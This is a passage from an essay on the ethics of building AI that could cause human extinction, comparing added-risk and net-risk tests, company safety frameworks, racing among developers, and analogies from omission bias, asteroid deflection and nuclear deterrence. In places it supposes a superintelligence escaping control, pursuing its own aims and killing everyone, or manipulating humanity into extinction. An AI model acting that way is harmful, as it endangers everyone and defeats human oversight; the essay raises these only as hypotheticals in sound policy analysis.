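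### Whether rivals' conduct is fixed

The 12% has to describe what rivals would do without the firm, which may differ from what they are doing now in response to it. Suppose they are racing partly because the firm is, and would slow down if it left. The risk without the firm might then be 9%, and the firm would be adding two points by taking part.

Rivals respond to one another. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson recalls friends asking how he could defend OpenAI, where he was then working on safety. They thought OpenAI and Microsoft had baited Google into a race. If they were right, OpenAI could not excuse its own speed by pointing to Google's.

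Amodei's case for Anthropic depends on rivals responding to its example. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. After a few recruits did so, he writes, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and admits that it works best for the leading company, whose lead also accelerates the whole field. A fair estimate of a firm's effect on risk has to assume that rivals respond to its speed as well as to its good example.

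A firm can also create the baseline that it later uses to justify itself. Suppose the risk of extinction would have been 9% if the firm had never existed. Its first product provokes rivals into a race, which raises the risk to 12% whether or not the firm continues. The firm continues, and its safety work lowers the risk to 11%. Its decision to continue has reduced the risk by one percentage point, but the risk is still two points higher than if the firm had never existed. Continuing may still be the right choice by then, just as someone who has started a fire should help to put it out, but the firm can't claim to have reduced the risk overall.

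There is also some evidence that rivals might agree to slow down. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, both responded favourably after Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026. This evidence is weak because a favourable response is not a commitment to slow down.

Governments are a harder case. Amodei warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI might leave it to authoritarian powers. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland wants to find out whether China would slow down before assuming that it won't. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if the talks failed and China's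 leaders seemed determined to race regardless.

Suppose, in the example, that trying for an agreement under which nobody builds has a 20% chance of success, and that success would bring the risk down to 2%. If the talks fail, the firm joins the race late and the risk is 12% instead of 11%. The average risk is then 10%, a point lower than if the firm had never tried. The attempt would be a mistake only if failure pushed the risk above about 13%. So the firm can have good reason to try for an outcome that is unlikely and that it cannot achieve alone.

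### Rules that refer to other developers

AI companies have had to choose baselines for their own rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company will prevent severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is far short of extinction, but the same reasoning applies.

The "Marginal risk" clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers the case where another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, but only after rigorously confirming that this has happened and judging that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the company's statement that in such a case it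 "may adjust our requirements". The announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), gives the conditions in the next sentence, and they make the clause much narrower than the quoted line suggests.

The condition about overall risk is the weak point because its baseline is the world after the rival's release. Once rivals have raised the risk from 2% to 12%, a firm that leaves it at 12% has not increased it, even if the firm has adopted some of the practices that raised it. One reckless developer could therefore lead several more careful ones to lower their safety standards to just above its own.

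How much a rival's system matters to the comparison depends on the danger. If anyone who wants to make a weapon can already get the same help from a rival's unguarded model, OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing to give it. But each system that might escape human control adds a new danger, however many others exist, so a rival's system does not justify building another.

Elsewhere, OpenAI uses a fixed baseline. To judge whether a model helps novices make biological or chemical weapons, it compares the model with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers compliance with European and Californian rules, keeps that date. The fixed date matters because small increases add up. If each model gave 20% more help than the one before, people would have about six times as much help after ten models, although no single release had looked alarming.

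Anthropic changed its baseline in 2026. It had previously promised to reduce the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other companies did. The July 2026 version of its policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. It says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

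The policy sets conditions on this kind of argument. If the industry's overall risk is high and Anthropic goes ahead partly because its own contribution is relatively small given other companies' systems, it must publish how it compares with its competitors, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the decision needs approval from the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Anthropic also commits to acknowledging when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms. Under that commitment, the firm in the example would have to report the 11% as well as the one-point reduction.

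Anthropic makes firmer commitments for two situations. If it has a highly capable model and a significant lead over competitors, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses that lead. If all the competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed those measures, and delay if it has to. Neither commitment covers the situation in the example, a close race between companies with poor safety. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it does not promise to, so if all ten firms had this policy, none of them would have to stop.

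The change may also affect rivals. GovAI, a research group that studies AI policy, worries in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. GovAI still thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in place that it won't follow. Both points seem right. But if other companies do weaken their commitments, Anthropic will have helped create the careless competition that its new policy assumes.

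The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, uses a comparison that is harder to abuse. A company can skip some testing for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the code appeared or have gone through a full risk assessment, and the company must have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, so a reckless rival's model would not qualify. Similarly, under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds further safeguards.

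### One release or all of them

Each new model adds to the total risk, even if it is as safe as the last one. A limit on risk therefore means little until we know whether it applies to one model, one company, or everything the industry ever builds.

Scott Aaronson's 2% limit shows how much the choice of baseline matters. In *Should GPT exist?*, he proposed this "Faust parameter" in February 2023 as the highest chance of existential catastrophe he might accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Häggström gives a different reason for the figure, the hope that AI will save us from other dangers.

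That reason is closer to what Aaronson wrote a few weeks later. He said that even before AI, he had put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century far above 2%, because of nuclear war, runaway climate change and the collapse of ecosystems. He put the probability at about 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and gave a similar or higher probability that it would do so in saving humanity. On balance he favoured continuing, with extreme caution. His 2% estimate is separate from the 2% risk he would accept, though the numbers happen to match.

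Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model. If a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6, GPT-7 and every new model from other companies. After a few dozen releases, he writes, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving n releases is 0.98<sup>n</sup>, which falls below one half at the 35th. Keeping the total risk from 35 releases to 2% would require limiting the risk from each to about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700.

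The risks of the releases may not be independent. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the usual way of building these models is deadly, and a 98% chance that it is harmless. A safe first release would show that the method is harmless, so later releases would add no risk, and the total for all 35 would be 2%. Real models fall somewhere between this case and full independence. A safe release is some evidence that a similar model will be safe, but much weaker evidence about a far more capable one, which might be able to do things its predecessor could not.

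The benefits do not accumulate with each release as the risks do. In the example, dangers other than advanced AI carry a 2% risk over the century, so AI could remove at most two percentage points of risk, however many models companies released. The hope of escaping those dangers can therefore justify taking a limited risk once, but not taking the same risk again with every release.

Häggström's warning is therefore not an objection to Aaronson's original definition. Aaronson's 2% was the risk he would accept in exchange for all the answers together, so it works best as a single risk allowance for the whole of AI development. Dividing that allowance among companies would still be difficult.

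Anthropic has moved partway towards a larger unit by publishing a risk report every three to six months that covers all of its publicly available models instead of a single release. This prevents a company from making its risk look smaller by dividing it among many products. But if Anthropic accepted a 2% risk of extinction with each report, the total risk would still reach about one half after 35 reports, or roughly 9 to 17 years, even if Anthropic were the only developer.

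### The case for each test

In the example, the firm's own systems add three points of risk, while its influence on rivals removes four. The firm fails the added-risk test, which doesn't count the reduction, but passes the net-risk test if its rivals would build advanced AI even if the firm didn't.

The best argument for the added-risk test is that it leaves less room for error. A firm can examine its own systems, at least to some extent, but it can only guess how its competitors would have behaved without it, and it has strong reasons to guess in its own favor. Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed rules for slowing down. Amodei may be sincere, but a firm in that position should not be the only judge of how much good it does by staying in the race.

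When many firms can act alone, a small tendency to err is enough to cause trouble. Suppose that building advanced AI would raise the risk, and that each of ten firms has a 30% chance of wrongly concluding that its own entry would lower it. If the firms judge independently, the chance that at least one builds is about 97%. Philosophers call this problem the "unilateralist's curse". The added-risk test avoids it by forbidding every firm to count the benefit it is most likely to exaggerate. If all ten firms obeyed the test, the risk would stay at 2%.

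But the test works well only if everyone follows it. If one careful firm follows it and nine others don't, the risk is 12% instead of 11%. The firm has done nothing wrong by the test, but everyone is in greater danger as a result.

The net-risk test protects people better when the estimates are good, for the same reason that doctors accept some side effects. It also avoids having to decide which risks to attribute to AI, because it considers only the total. Aaronson expects AI to be part of everything that happens from now on, so even the survivors of a collapse could still argue about how much AI was to blame. Anyone applying the added-risk test has to settle that argument in advance.

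The net-risk test need not justify the race either. Each of the ten firms went wrong by treating the others' conduct as fixed. If we apply the test to what they do together, we compare a risk of 11% if they build with 2% if they don't, so they should not build. A government able to stop all ten would reach the same answer with either test.

The two tests give different results when building would lower the total risk even with every developer's conduct included. Suppose the risk without advanced AI were 20% instead of 2%, far higher than most published estimates, and building would lower it to 11%. Building would then pass the net-risk test but still fail the added-risk test. Defenders of the added-risk test would have to tell everyone to live with a 20% chance of extinction when an 11% chance was available, because the builders would cause part of the 11%.

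## Whether risks people impose are worse than risks they fail to prevent

Defenders of the added-risk test can reply that killing people is worse than failing to save them. If an AI destroys humanity, its builders will have killed everyone, whereas people who decline to build an AI that would have stopped a deadly pandemic will not have killed anyone, even if the pandemic destroys humanity. Most people accept this distinction in everyday life and don't consider someone who gives nothing to famine relief a murderer. The distinction has no place in the net-risk test, under which a percentage point of extinction risk from an asteroid counts the same as a point from a laboratory.

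### Nature, other people and oneself

*Extinction of the human species* sorts the possible causes of extinction into outside threats, such as asteroids, and threats that people create, such as war. To judge a developer, we also have to separate what the developer does from what other people do. An asteroid can't wrong the people it kills, but a terrorist who releases a virus wrongs everyone who dies from it. A developer who could have prevented the attack has at worst failed to stop someone else from committing murder.

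Most background risk comes from people, according to both Ord's and the superforecasters' estimates. The case for AI is therefore mostly that it would protect people from one another, and only slightly from nature.

The philosopher Bernard Williams doubted that we are as responsible for what others do as for what we do ourselves. In his 1973 example, a captain is about to have twenty villagers shot, but offers to free nineteen if a visitor named Jim shoots the other one. Williams thought Jim should probably accept, but he objected to moral theories that make the answer obvious, as if it didn't matter that Jim would be the killer. For AI, this is a reason to hesitate before risking everyone's life to stop somebody else from killing everyone, but it is much weaker than a prohibition.

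Some of the danger also comes from the governments that would decide whether to build superintelligence. A nuclear-armed state that built it to end the danger of nuclear war would be protecting people partly from its own missiles. The state could reduce that danger without superintelligence, for instance by taking its missiles off high alert. If superintelligence would remove two percentage points of risk, and the government could remove half a point by changing its own nuclear policy, only the other 1.5 points count in favour of building.

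### Doing and allowing

In a 1967 paper on abortion, Philippa Foot imagined a hospital that could save five patients by making a certain gas, but doing so would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who can't be moved. Foot thought the hospital must not make the gas, even though nobody wants the sixth patient to die. But she thought that if a scarce drug could save either one patient or five, the hospital may give it to the five. She explained the difference by arguing that the duty not to injure people is stronger than the duty to help them.

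An AI built to prevent pandemics looks more like the gas than the drug. Its makers hope to save lives, and any deaths it causes would be an unwanted by-product. Under Warren Quinn's 1989 account of the distinction, they could not excuse those deaths by saying that the AI did the killing, or that they merely failed to switch it off in time. Quinn imagined someone in charge of a train that is running automatically to a rescue. A man is trapped on the track ahead, and the person in charge lets the train run on because stopping would end the rescue. Quinn counted this as doing harm, since the person wants the train to keep moving and its movement kills the man. A company that leaves a dangerous system running because it wants the system's work is in a similar position.

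Quinn also defended the distinction by arguing that if others could kill you whenever doing so would save more people, your life would not really be your own. But this argument is weaker when the same people face both dangers. The sixth patient gains nothing from the gas. If the six patients did not yet know who would be in which room, though, making the gas would cut each one's chance of dying from five in six to one in six, and all of them would want the hospital to make it. Extinction is closer to this case, because a pandemic and a hostile AI both threaten everyone.

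### Diverting a threat and creating one

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1976 that we may sometimes redirect a danger when we may not create one. In one of her examples, a Russian missile is heading for New York, and the American president can deflect it only onto Worcester, a much smaller city. In another, the president can stop the missile only by dropping an American bomb on Worcester, because the blast would destroy the missile. The same people die in both cases, but Thomson thought that the president could deflect the missile and could not drop the bomb. (In 2008 she changed her mind about a related case, and argued that a bystander may not turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one.)

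Redirecting a danger is also controversial in practice. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) mentions an argument against seeding hurricanes (treating their clouds to weaken the storm). The argument is that even if seeding reduced the total harm, it would hurt different people, and the officials who ordered it would be responsible.

Building a superintelligence to prevent pandemics creates a new danger rather than diverting an existing one, because a hostile AI would exist only if somebody built it. In that respect it is like the bomb on Worcester. Putting a machine in control of missiles that already exist would be closer to a diversion. Thomson's distinction therefore counts against superintelligence, but how heavily depends on how much danger people are already in. The people of Worcester were safe until the president acted. If the missile had been about to destroy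 both cities, the American bomb would have left Worcester no worse off, and the objection to dropping it would be much weaker. People who face a 20% chance of extinction without AI are between these two cases.

### How much more an imposed risk should count

Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, reply that a death in a pandemic is as bad as a death caused by AI. James Rachels defended a similar claim in 1975 with two stories. In one, a man drowns his young cousin to gain an inheritance. In the other, a man goes to do the same, finds that the boy has slipped and hit his head, and watches him drown. The second man seems as wicked as the first, so Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in itself. But both men wanted the child dead, whereas someone who declines to build AI does not want a pandemic. The difference does not matter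 in these stories, but it may matter in other cases.

Between the two tests lies the view that an imposed risk counts for more, but not infinitely more. Let *a* be the risk that builders add, *b* the risk they remove, and *w* the number of points removed that it takes to justify adding one. Building is then acceptable if

w × a < b

The net-risk test sets *w* at 1, and the added-risk test in effect makes it infinite. Suppose again that the chance of extinction is 20% without advanced AI and 11% with it, and that AI itself accounts for 6 of the 11 points. Building it adds those 6 points and removes 15 points of other risk, so it is acceptable if *w* is below 2.5.

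Many philosophers who believe in constraints against killing think people may violate them when enough is at stake. Robert Nozick, a strong defender of individual rights, left open in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) whether people may do so to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". This idea can be applied to extinction in two ways, which give very different answers.

One way to decide when a constraint against doing harm gives way is to compare the harm prevented with the harm done. Someone might refuse to kill one person to save five, but agree to save a thousand. With extinction, both harms are the death of everyone, so only the probabilities can differ. If the constraint gives way only at a thousand to one, removing 15 percentage points of risk justifies adding no more than 0.015 percentage points.

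The other is to set a fixed amount of good that must be at stake. Cutting the risk from 20% to 11% would save 720 million lives on average, which would meet almost any such threshold. Even cutting it from 3% to 2.999% would save 80,000 lives on average, which many people would also consider enough. So when everyone's life is at stake, a fixed threshold gives nearly the same answers as the net-risk test. Defenders of the threshold could avoid this by requiring the catastrophe to be likely or imminent, as it usually is in the examples that make breaking a constraint seem right.

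### Consent to a risk that makes you safer

Häggström thinks the closest precedent for the problem of consent is geoengineering, meaning large-scale intervention in the climate, because it too could affect almost everyone. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that anything short of an individual veto should not be called informed consent, because people cannot opt out. Häggström instead wants a democratic decision, which would require elections in which AI risk is a central issue. He thinks AI companies need a democratic mandate even if their plans succeed, because success would still transform every part of society.

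Perhaps builders need no consent for an act that makes everyone safer. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. It is hard to see how anyone could reasonably reject a launch that cuts their own chance of dying in a catastrophe from 3% to 2%.

But a launch can lower the total risk over a century while raising it for some people alive today. Suppose the background risk is 0.03% a year, and a launch carries a 1% risk of killing everyone but removes all later danger. A child with 80 years left would face a risk of about 2.4% without the launch and 1% with it. A person with ten years left would face only 0.3% without it, so the launch would more than triple their chance of dying in a catastrophe. They might still accept it in the hope of the medical benefits Bostrom describes, but they could reasonably object if safety were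 the only reason for launching.

People can also object to how someone treats them, even when it lowers their risk. A surgeon who operates on a competent adult against their will wrongs them, however good the odds. But governments quarantine people and add chlorine to drinking water without asking each person, because people can't make those choices separately. People can't decide separately about superintelligence either. This supports Häggström's demand for a public decision, though it doesn't imply that the public must say no. It also means that a company could do wrong by launching superintelligence without a public decision, even if the launch reduced the total risk.

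### Whom extinction wrongs

Some philosophers think extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. Others think it is also bad because there would be no more happiness, art or science. They disagree most clearly about extinction without killing. Suppose a superintelligence used good arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, and the last person died peacefully about 120 years later. On the first view, this need not be bad. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick took the second view, and called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

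*What's wrong with human extinction?* (Finneron-Burns, 2017) examines four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would prevent people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people to suffer or die, and traumatise them psychologically. She argues that, on a theory like Scanlon's, only the harms to existing people count, because wronging requires somebody with a complaint. Critics reply that the theory itself doesn't rule out complaints on behalf of people who would never be born.

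A few philosophers who would welcome the end of humanity still care how it happens. David Benatar, who thinks being born is always a harm, objects to any extinction by killing. Knutsson (2022) argues that someone who thinks extinction would be less bad than continued existence may campaign to spend less on asteroid defence and more on preventing violence. That argument covers ordinary decisions about priorities and does not extend to killing anyone.

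These views concern how bad extinction would be, or whom it would wrong, but mostly leave open whether causing it is worse than allowing it. An asteroid and an AI that killed the same people in the same way would cause the same suffering and leave the same empty world. Someone who mourns the loss of future generations has a stronger reason to prevent both. Finneron-Burns's theory allows for a difference, since people may have a complaint against a company that endangers them but not against an asteroid. But if their government could have deflected the asteroid and neglected to, they would have a complaint against the government.

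### What experiments show about these judgments

In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (2012, a reprint of a 1990 study), Ritov and Baron tested how people weigh harms from action against harms from inaction. Participants imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying from flu. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could kill some children. Participants gave the highest death rate from the vaccine at which they would still vaccinate.

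Anyone who cares only about the child's survival should accept any rate below 10. Most participants gave a figure well below 9. Among those who showed this reluctance, the average was about 5, and some would accept no risk from the vaccine. In the earlier formula, an average of 5 corresponds to a *w* of 2.

Similar attitudes appear among people who have made real decisions. For *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues mailed 200 surveys to subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. KVNF (2015) reported that parents who objected to the whooping cough vaccine would accept, on average, only 2.4 deaths per 10,000 from the imaginary flu vaccine. That corresponds to a *w* of about 4.2. In the example where AI cuts the total risk from 20% to 11%, building is acceptable at a *w* of 2 but not at 4.2, so an attitude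 this strong could change the decision.

Psychologists call the tendency *omission bias*. Baron and Ritov describe another experiment, in which a tennis player wants his opponent to eat a salad dressing that will make the opponent ill. Ten of 33 participants thought it was worse for the player to recommend the dressing than to say nothing while the opponent chose it, and nobody thought silence was worse. FORRT's replication database page *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* lists a successful repeat, with 313 participants, of an experiment from the same study. The vaccine results are more disputed. In *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, Connolly and Reb question whether that research shows such a bias at all.

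Other psychologists asked 185 people, mostly American students, to compare natural and human-made misfortunes in ten pairs that did equal harm, such as electrical burns from a nearby lightning strike and from a fallen power line. In nine pairs, significantly more people judged the human-made version more dangerous, and in seven, more people called it worse. Individually, 97 of the participants showed a significant preference for natural misfortunes, and none showed one for human-made misfortunes.

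Blame might explain this preference, since a fallen power line may be somebody's fault. A second group of 91 people held a perpetrator more responsible for the human-made version in nine of the ten pairs. But the preference for natural hazards seemed to remain after the researchers controlled for responsibility and outrage, and people did not consistently rate human-made harm as more unfair. With only ten pairs, this is weak evidence about what caused the preference. The study also concerned personal injuries, so it is a poor guide to what people think about extinction.

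These results are a good reason to distrust a gut feeling that AI risk must be worse than pandemic risk, but they do not prove the feeling wrong. Ritov and Baron describe omission bias as applying the distinction between acts and omissions where it is irrelevant, which allows that it could be relevant elsewhere. A parent deciding whether to vaccinate is trying to protect one child, who faces both the risk from the vaccine and the risk from the disease. An AI company would be endangering billions of strangers, partly for its own profit, so they may have a complaint that the child does not.

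In a variation of the vaccine experiment that is closer to the case of extinction, the bias shrank sharply when participants learned that the children the vaccine would kill would have died of flu anyway. The bias might also shrink if an AI and a pandemic would kill the same people. But an AI launched in 2030 and a pandemic in 2090 would mostly kill different people, so the result only partly applies to risks spread over a century.

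Participants also became more reluctant to vaccinate when they heard that the vaccine was dangerous only to a certain group of children, even though the overall risk was unchanged and they had no way to test whether their child was in the group. It normally makes sense to find out first, but nobody in the experiment could, so the reluctance gained them nothing. With AI, waiting is reasonable if research might reveal whether a system is aligned, and less reasonable if nobody will ever be able to tell.

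### The asteroid deflection dilemma

In the 1990s, researchers at American weapons laboratories were discussing how to deflect asteroids with nuclear explosions. Sagan and Ostro (1994) warned in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* that anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. They calculated that explosions totalling only about 60 megatons could make the asteroid 1991 OA hit the Earth in 2070. Once astronomers had catalogued all of the roughly 2,000 asteroids at least a kilometre wide, an attacker might need only a few years to find a suitable one and send it at the Earth.

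Sagan and Ostro estimated that an impact would cause a global catastrophe about once every 500,000 years on average. Such an impact might kill 1.5 billion people, so this is not an estimate of extinction risk. Even a perfect defence would remove a risk of only 1 in 500,000 a year. If the chance that someone used the technology to cause an equally bad impact were 1 in 100,000 a year, the danger would be five times as great with the technology as without it. Sagan and Ostro gave no figure for misuse, but thought it had "unknown but probably much higher annual probabilities" than a natural impact. They pointed out that Hitler and Stalin had both ruled modern industrial states.

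If they were right, the net-risk test is enough to reject the technology, and nobody has to decide whether causing an impact is worse than allowing one. The dispute is then about how likely misuse is. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, by the charity Founders Pledge, argues that Sagan and others overstated that likelihood. (An SSSB is a small solar system body, such as an asteroid.) A defender only has to make the asteroid miss, while an attacker has to hit a small target from a great distance. The asteroid would take months or longer to arrive, so the people targeted might have time to deflect it. Anyone who could move an asteroid could probably also make a biological weapon, which would be cheaper. Sagan and Ostro had accepted that aiming an asteroid was harder than deflecting one, but not orders of magnitude harder.

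The added-risk test gives a different answer if Founders Pledge is right. If the chance of misuse is only 1 in 5 million a year, deflection technology would remove ten times as much risk as it added. The strict test would still forbid the technology, but it would be easily acceptable at a *w* of 2 or 4.2.

The two technologies also differ in who would do the killing. If a tyrant used a deflection system to steer an asteroid into Earth, the tyrant would bear most of the blame, not the engineers who built the system. The same is true of a terrorist who uses an AI to design a virus. But if a superintelligence pursued its own aims and killed everyone, there would be no such person to blame, and the charge that its makers caused the deaths would be much stronger.

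Sagan and Ostro recommended a survey, which they expected to cost about $300 million, and advised governments to develop deflection only after astronomers had found an asteroid on a collision course. If the warning came decades ahead, waiting would add almost no risk of an impact, and there would be no deflection technology to misuse in the meantime. Astronomers might have only a few months' warning of a comet from the outer solar system, but Sagan and Ostro thought that a defence against such comets was unaffordable and would bring even less acceptable dangers. Their advice is harder to apply to pandemics, because a new virus could spread around the world within weeks, before anyone had time to build a defence.

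## Nuclear deterrence as a precedent

Sagan and Ostro could advise governments to wait because nobody had yet built a system for moving asteroids. It was too late to give the same advice about nuclear weapons, which already existed. From the 1950s onwards, philosophers argued over whether a country may keep weapons that might end humanity in order to prevent some other disaster.

Nuclear deterrence is the threat of retaliation so terrible that no rival could gain by attacking. The threat works only if enough weapons would survive a surprise attack, which is one reason for hiding missiles in submarines. The rival must also believe that someone might fire them. In *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, the political scientist Joseph Nye (2023) calls the resulting difficulty the "usability paradox", because weapons that would never be used cannot deter an attack, but weapons that are easy to use make nuclear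 war more likely. Rendall (2007) notes that nuclear weapons are often described as a "Faustian bargain" because they make war less likely but far worse if it happens.

### Whether freedom is worth the risk

The German philosopher Karl Jaspers addressed the question in a 1957 speech and a 1958 book, later translated as *The Future of Mankind*. As Andrén recounts, Jaspers believed that nuclear war might soon end humanity, and looked for ways to avoid it. But he also feared totalitarian rule. People have often risked their lives for freedom because they thought life without it was not worth living. If one totalitarian power ruled the whole world, everyone would have to live without freedom, and Jaspers thought it might be right to risk humanity's existence to prevent that.

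The argument is weakest where it moves from a person's own life to everyone's. According to Worldview's *To the Summit—Reluctantly*, Jaspers's former student Hannah Arendt observed that a man may choose between liberty and death for himself but not for the whole human race. In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, the philosopher Jefferson McMahan (1986) argues that respect for liberty favours avoiding nuclear war. Under Soviet rule, people who would rather die than submit could still choose death, but a nuclear war would also kill people who would rather have lived.

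The philosophers Sidney Hook and Bertrand Russell argued about the same choice in the magazine *The New Leader* in 1958. Russell had said that if the Soviet Union would not agree to controlled disarmament, he would favour disarming alone, even if that meant Communist domination. (The Harvard Crimson's *Distinguished Dissenter* points out that his book *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* never advocates surrender.) In the *Trafalgar Square* chapter of his autobiography, Russell recalled that Hook thought the end of the human race would be better than Russian rule. Russell had replied that nobody knows the future, which may be far better than the past as long as people survive. His example was the Mongol empire, which was horrible under Genghis Khan and admirable soon afterwards under Kublai Khan. He admitted that Hook could have found examples on the other side.

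The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, only 33 years after this exchange. This gives some support to Russell's view, though a Soviet government with no rivals might have lasted much longer.

In *Partisan Review*, Hook (1962) called the view that anyone had to choose between war and surrender "patently absurd", since the balance of terror might hold until both sides agreed to disarm under supervision. He warned that if the West disarmed alone, it could end up "both Red and Dead". He also asked why, if it had been right to resist Hitler, it should be wicked to resist Communism. One answer is that people who fought Hitler expected the free world to survive. Hook thought it could survive this conflict too, so much of his disagreement with Russell was about how likely the worst outcome was.

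In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), the journalist Jonathan Schell accepted that a nuclear war might leave survivors, but argued that we still have no right to risk extinction, because if we lose, nobody will ever get another chance. He wrote that the risk may be only a fraction, but the stake is infinite, and "a fraction of infinity is still infinity". He argued that no political aim could justify such a risk, because political aims matter only if there are people to benefit from them.

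Schell's arithmetic has the same flaw as the no-risk rule. If every chance of extinction is infinitely bad, a 50% chance is no worse than a one-in-a-million chance. Schell wanted all countries to disarm together, but people would still know how to rebuild nuclear weapons, so abolition would also leave some chance of extinction, which his arithmetic counts as infinitely bad. Nye replies that we must treat the survival of future generations very carefully, but that this does not require removing every risk.

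### Kavka's disaster avoidance principle

The philosopher Gregory Kavka gave the most careful defence of the gamble in a 1980 paper, *Deterrence, Utility, and Rational Choice*. Kavka described a superpower as choosing between keeping its weapons, which risks nuclear war, and disarming, which risks domination by its rival. He treated nuclear war as the worse disaster but the less likely of the two.

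The usual way to choose a policy is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and pick the policy with the highest total. But as Seager (1984) explains in *Is Nuclear Deterrence Paradoxical?*, Kavka thought that nobody had reliable knowledge of how likely nuclear war was, so this method could not be used. Maximin, the rule that favours the option whose worst outcome is least bad, needs no probabilities. Under maximin, a superpower should disarm, because domination by its rival is better than nuclear war. But this would hold even if deterrence had one chance in a billion of leading to war and disarmament were certain to lead to domination, which Kavka found implausible.

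Kavka's alternative, the *disaster avoidance principle*, applies when people can tell which disaster is more likely but not how likely either is. Under this principle, they should choose the option with the lowest chance of ending in disaster. Suppose a patient with a serious illness must choose between two treatments. One sometimes leaves patients blind, and the other sometimes leaves them both blind and deaf. If the patient knows only that the first goes wrong much more often, it is reasonable to choose the second.

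Kavka limited the principle to disasters of roughly the same order of badness. Without that limit, following it would mean accepting a 9% chance of death to avoid a 10% chance of a broken leg. He then argued that domination was more likely under disarmament than nuclear war was under deterrence, and concluded that a utilitarian, who judges policies by their effects on everyone's welfare, could permit deterrence.

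#### Lackey and Goodin

Douglas Lackey had reached the opposite conclusion in *Missiles and Morals* (1982), also on utilitarian grounds, and he restates the argument in *Immoral Risks* (1985). He argues that a nuclear war between two armed superpowers would kill at least fifteen times as many people as a one-sided attack on a disarmed United States. If saving lives matters most, deterrence is better only if a two-sided war under deterrence is less than one-fifteenth as likely as a one-sided attack after disarmament. For example, if the chance of an attack on a disarmed country were 3%, the chance of war under deterrence would have to be below 0.2%. Lackey didn't believe deterrence was that safe.

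In *Doubts about Unilateral Nuclear Disarmament* (1983), Kavka replied that disarming might be more dangerous than Lackey supposed. Lackey counted deaths, but Kavka also worried about domination, which nuclear blackmail could bring about even if no bomb exploded.

The table shows what three rules recommend, assuming nuclear war would be fifteen times as bad as the disaster that might follow disarmament. The percentages are invented.

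| Chance of war if the country deters | Chance of disaster if it disarms | Kavka's principle | Expected harm | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40% | Deter | Deter | Disarm |
| 2% | 20% | Deter | Disarm | Disarm |
| 10% | 5% | Disarm | Disarm | Disarm |

Kavka's verdict changes only when the ranking of the two probabilities changes. Weighing expected harm gives a different answer in the second row, because war is a tenth as likely there but fifteen times as bad. If war were a hundred times as bad, weighing expected harm would favour disarming in every row.

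How much worse nuclear war is than Soviet domination depends largely on whether the war could cause extinction. McMahan argues that it's far more important for future generations to exist than for them to avoid Soviet domination. Someone who agrees, and who thinks nuclear war is likely to cause extinction, might judge it thousands of times worse than Soviet domination. The two disasters would then be too unequal for Kavka's principle to apply.

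We may not even be able to rank the policies by risk. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* notes that estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty. Often nobody knows whether a proposal such as cutting arsenals would raise or lower the risk. Kavka needed much less information than Lackey did, but he still needed to know which policy was more dangerous.

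Robert Goodin argued in *Nuclear disarmament as a moral certainty* (1985) that if nobody can responsibly put odds on deterrence failing, we should ask what is possible instead of what is probable. Deterrence can only make a nuclear war between two powers unlikely, while disarmament can make it impossible, so on his view people should not gamble on guessed odds when they could rule the disaster out.

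This argument is persuasive if one option rules out the disaster and the others are merely bad. It is weaker when every option could still lead to the same disaster. For example, a country that disarms alone can no longer fight a nuclear war, but it cannot stop two other countries from fighting one.

### Putting other countries at risk

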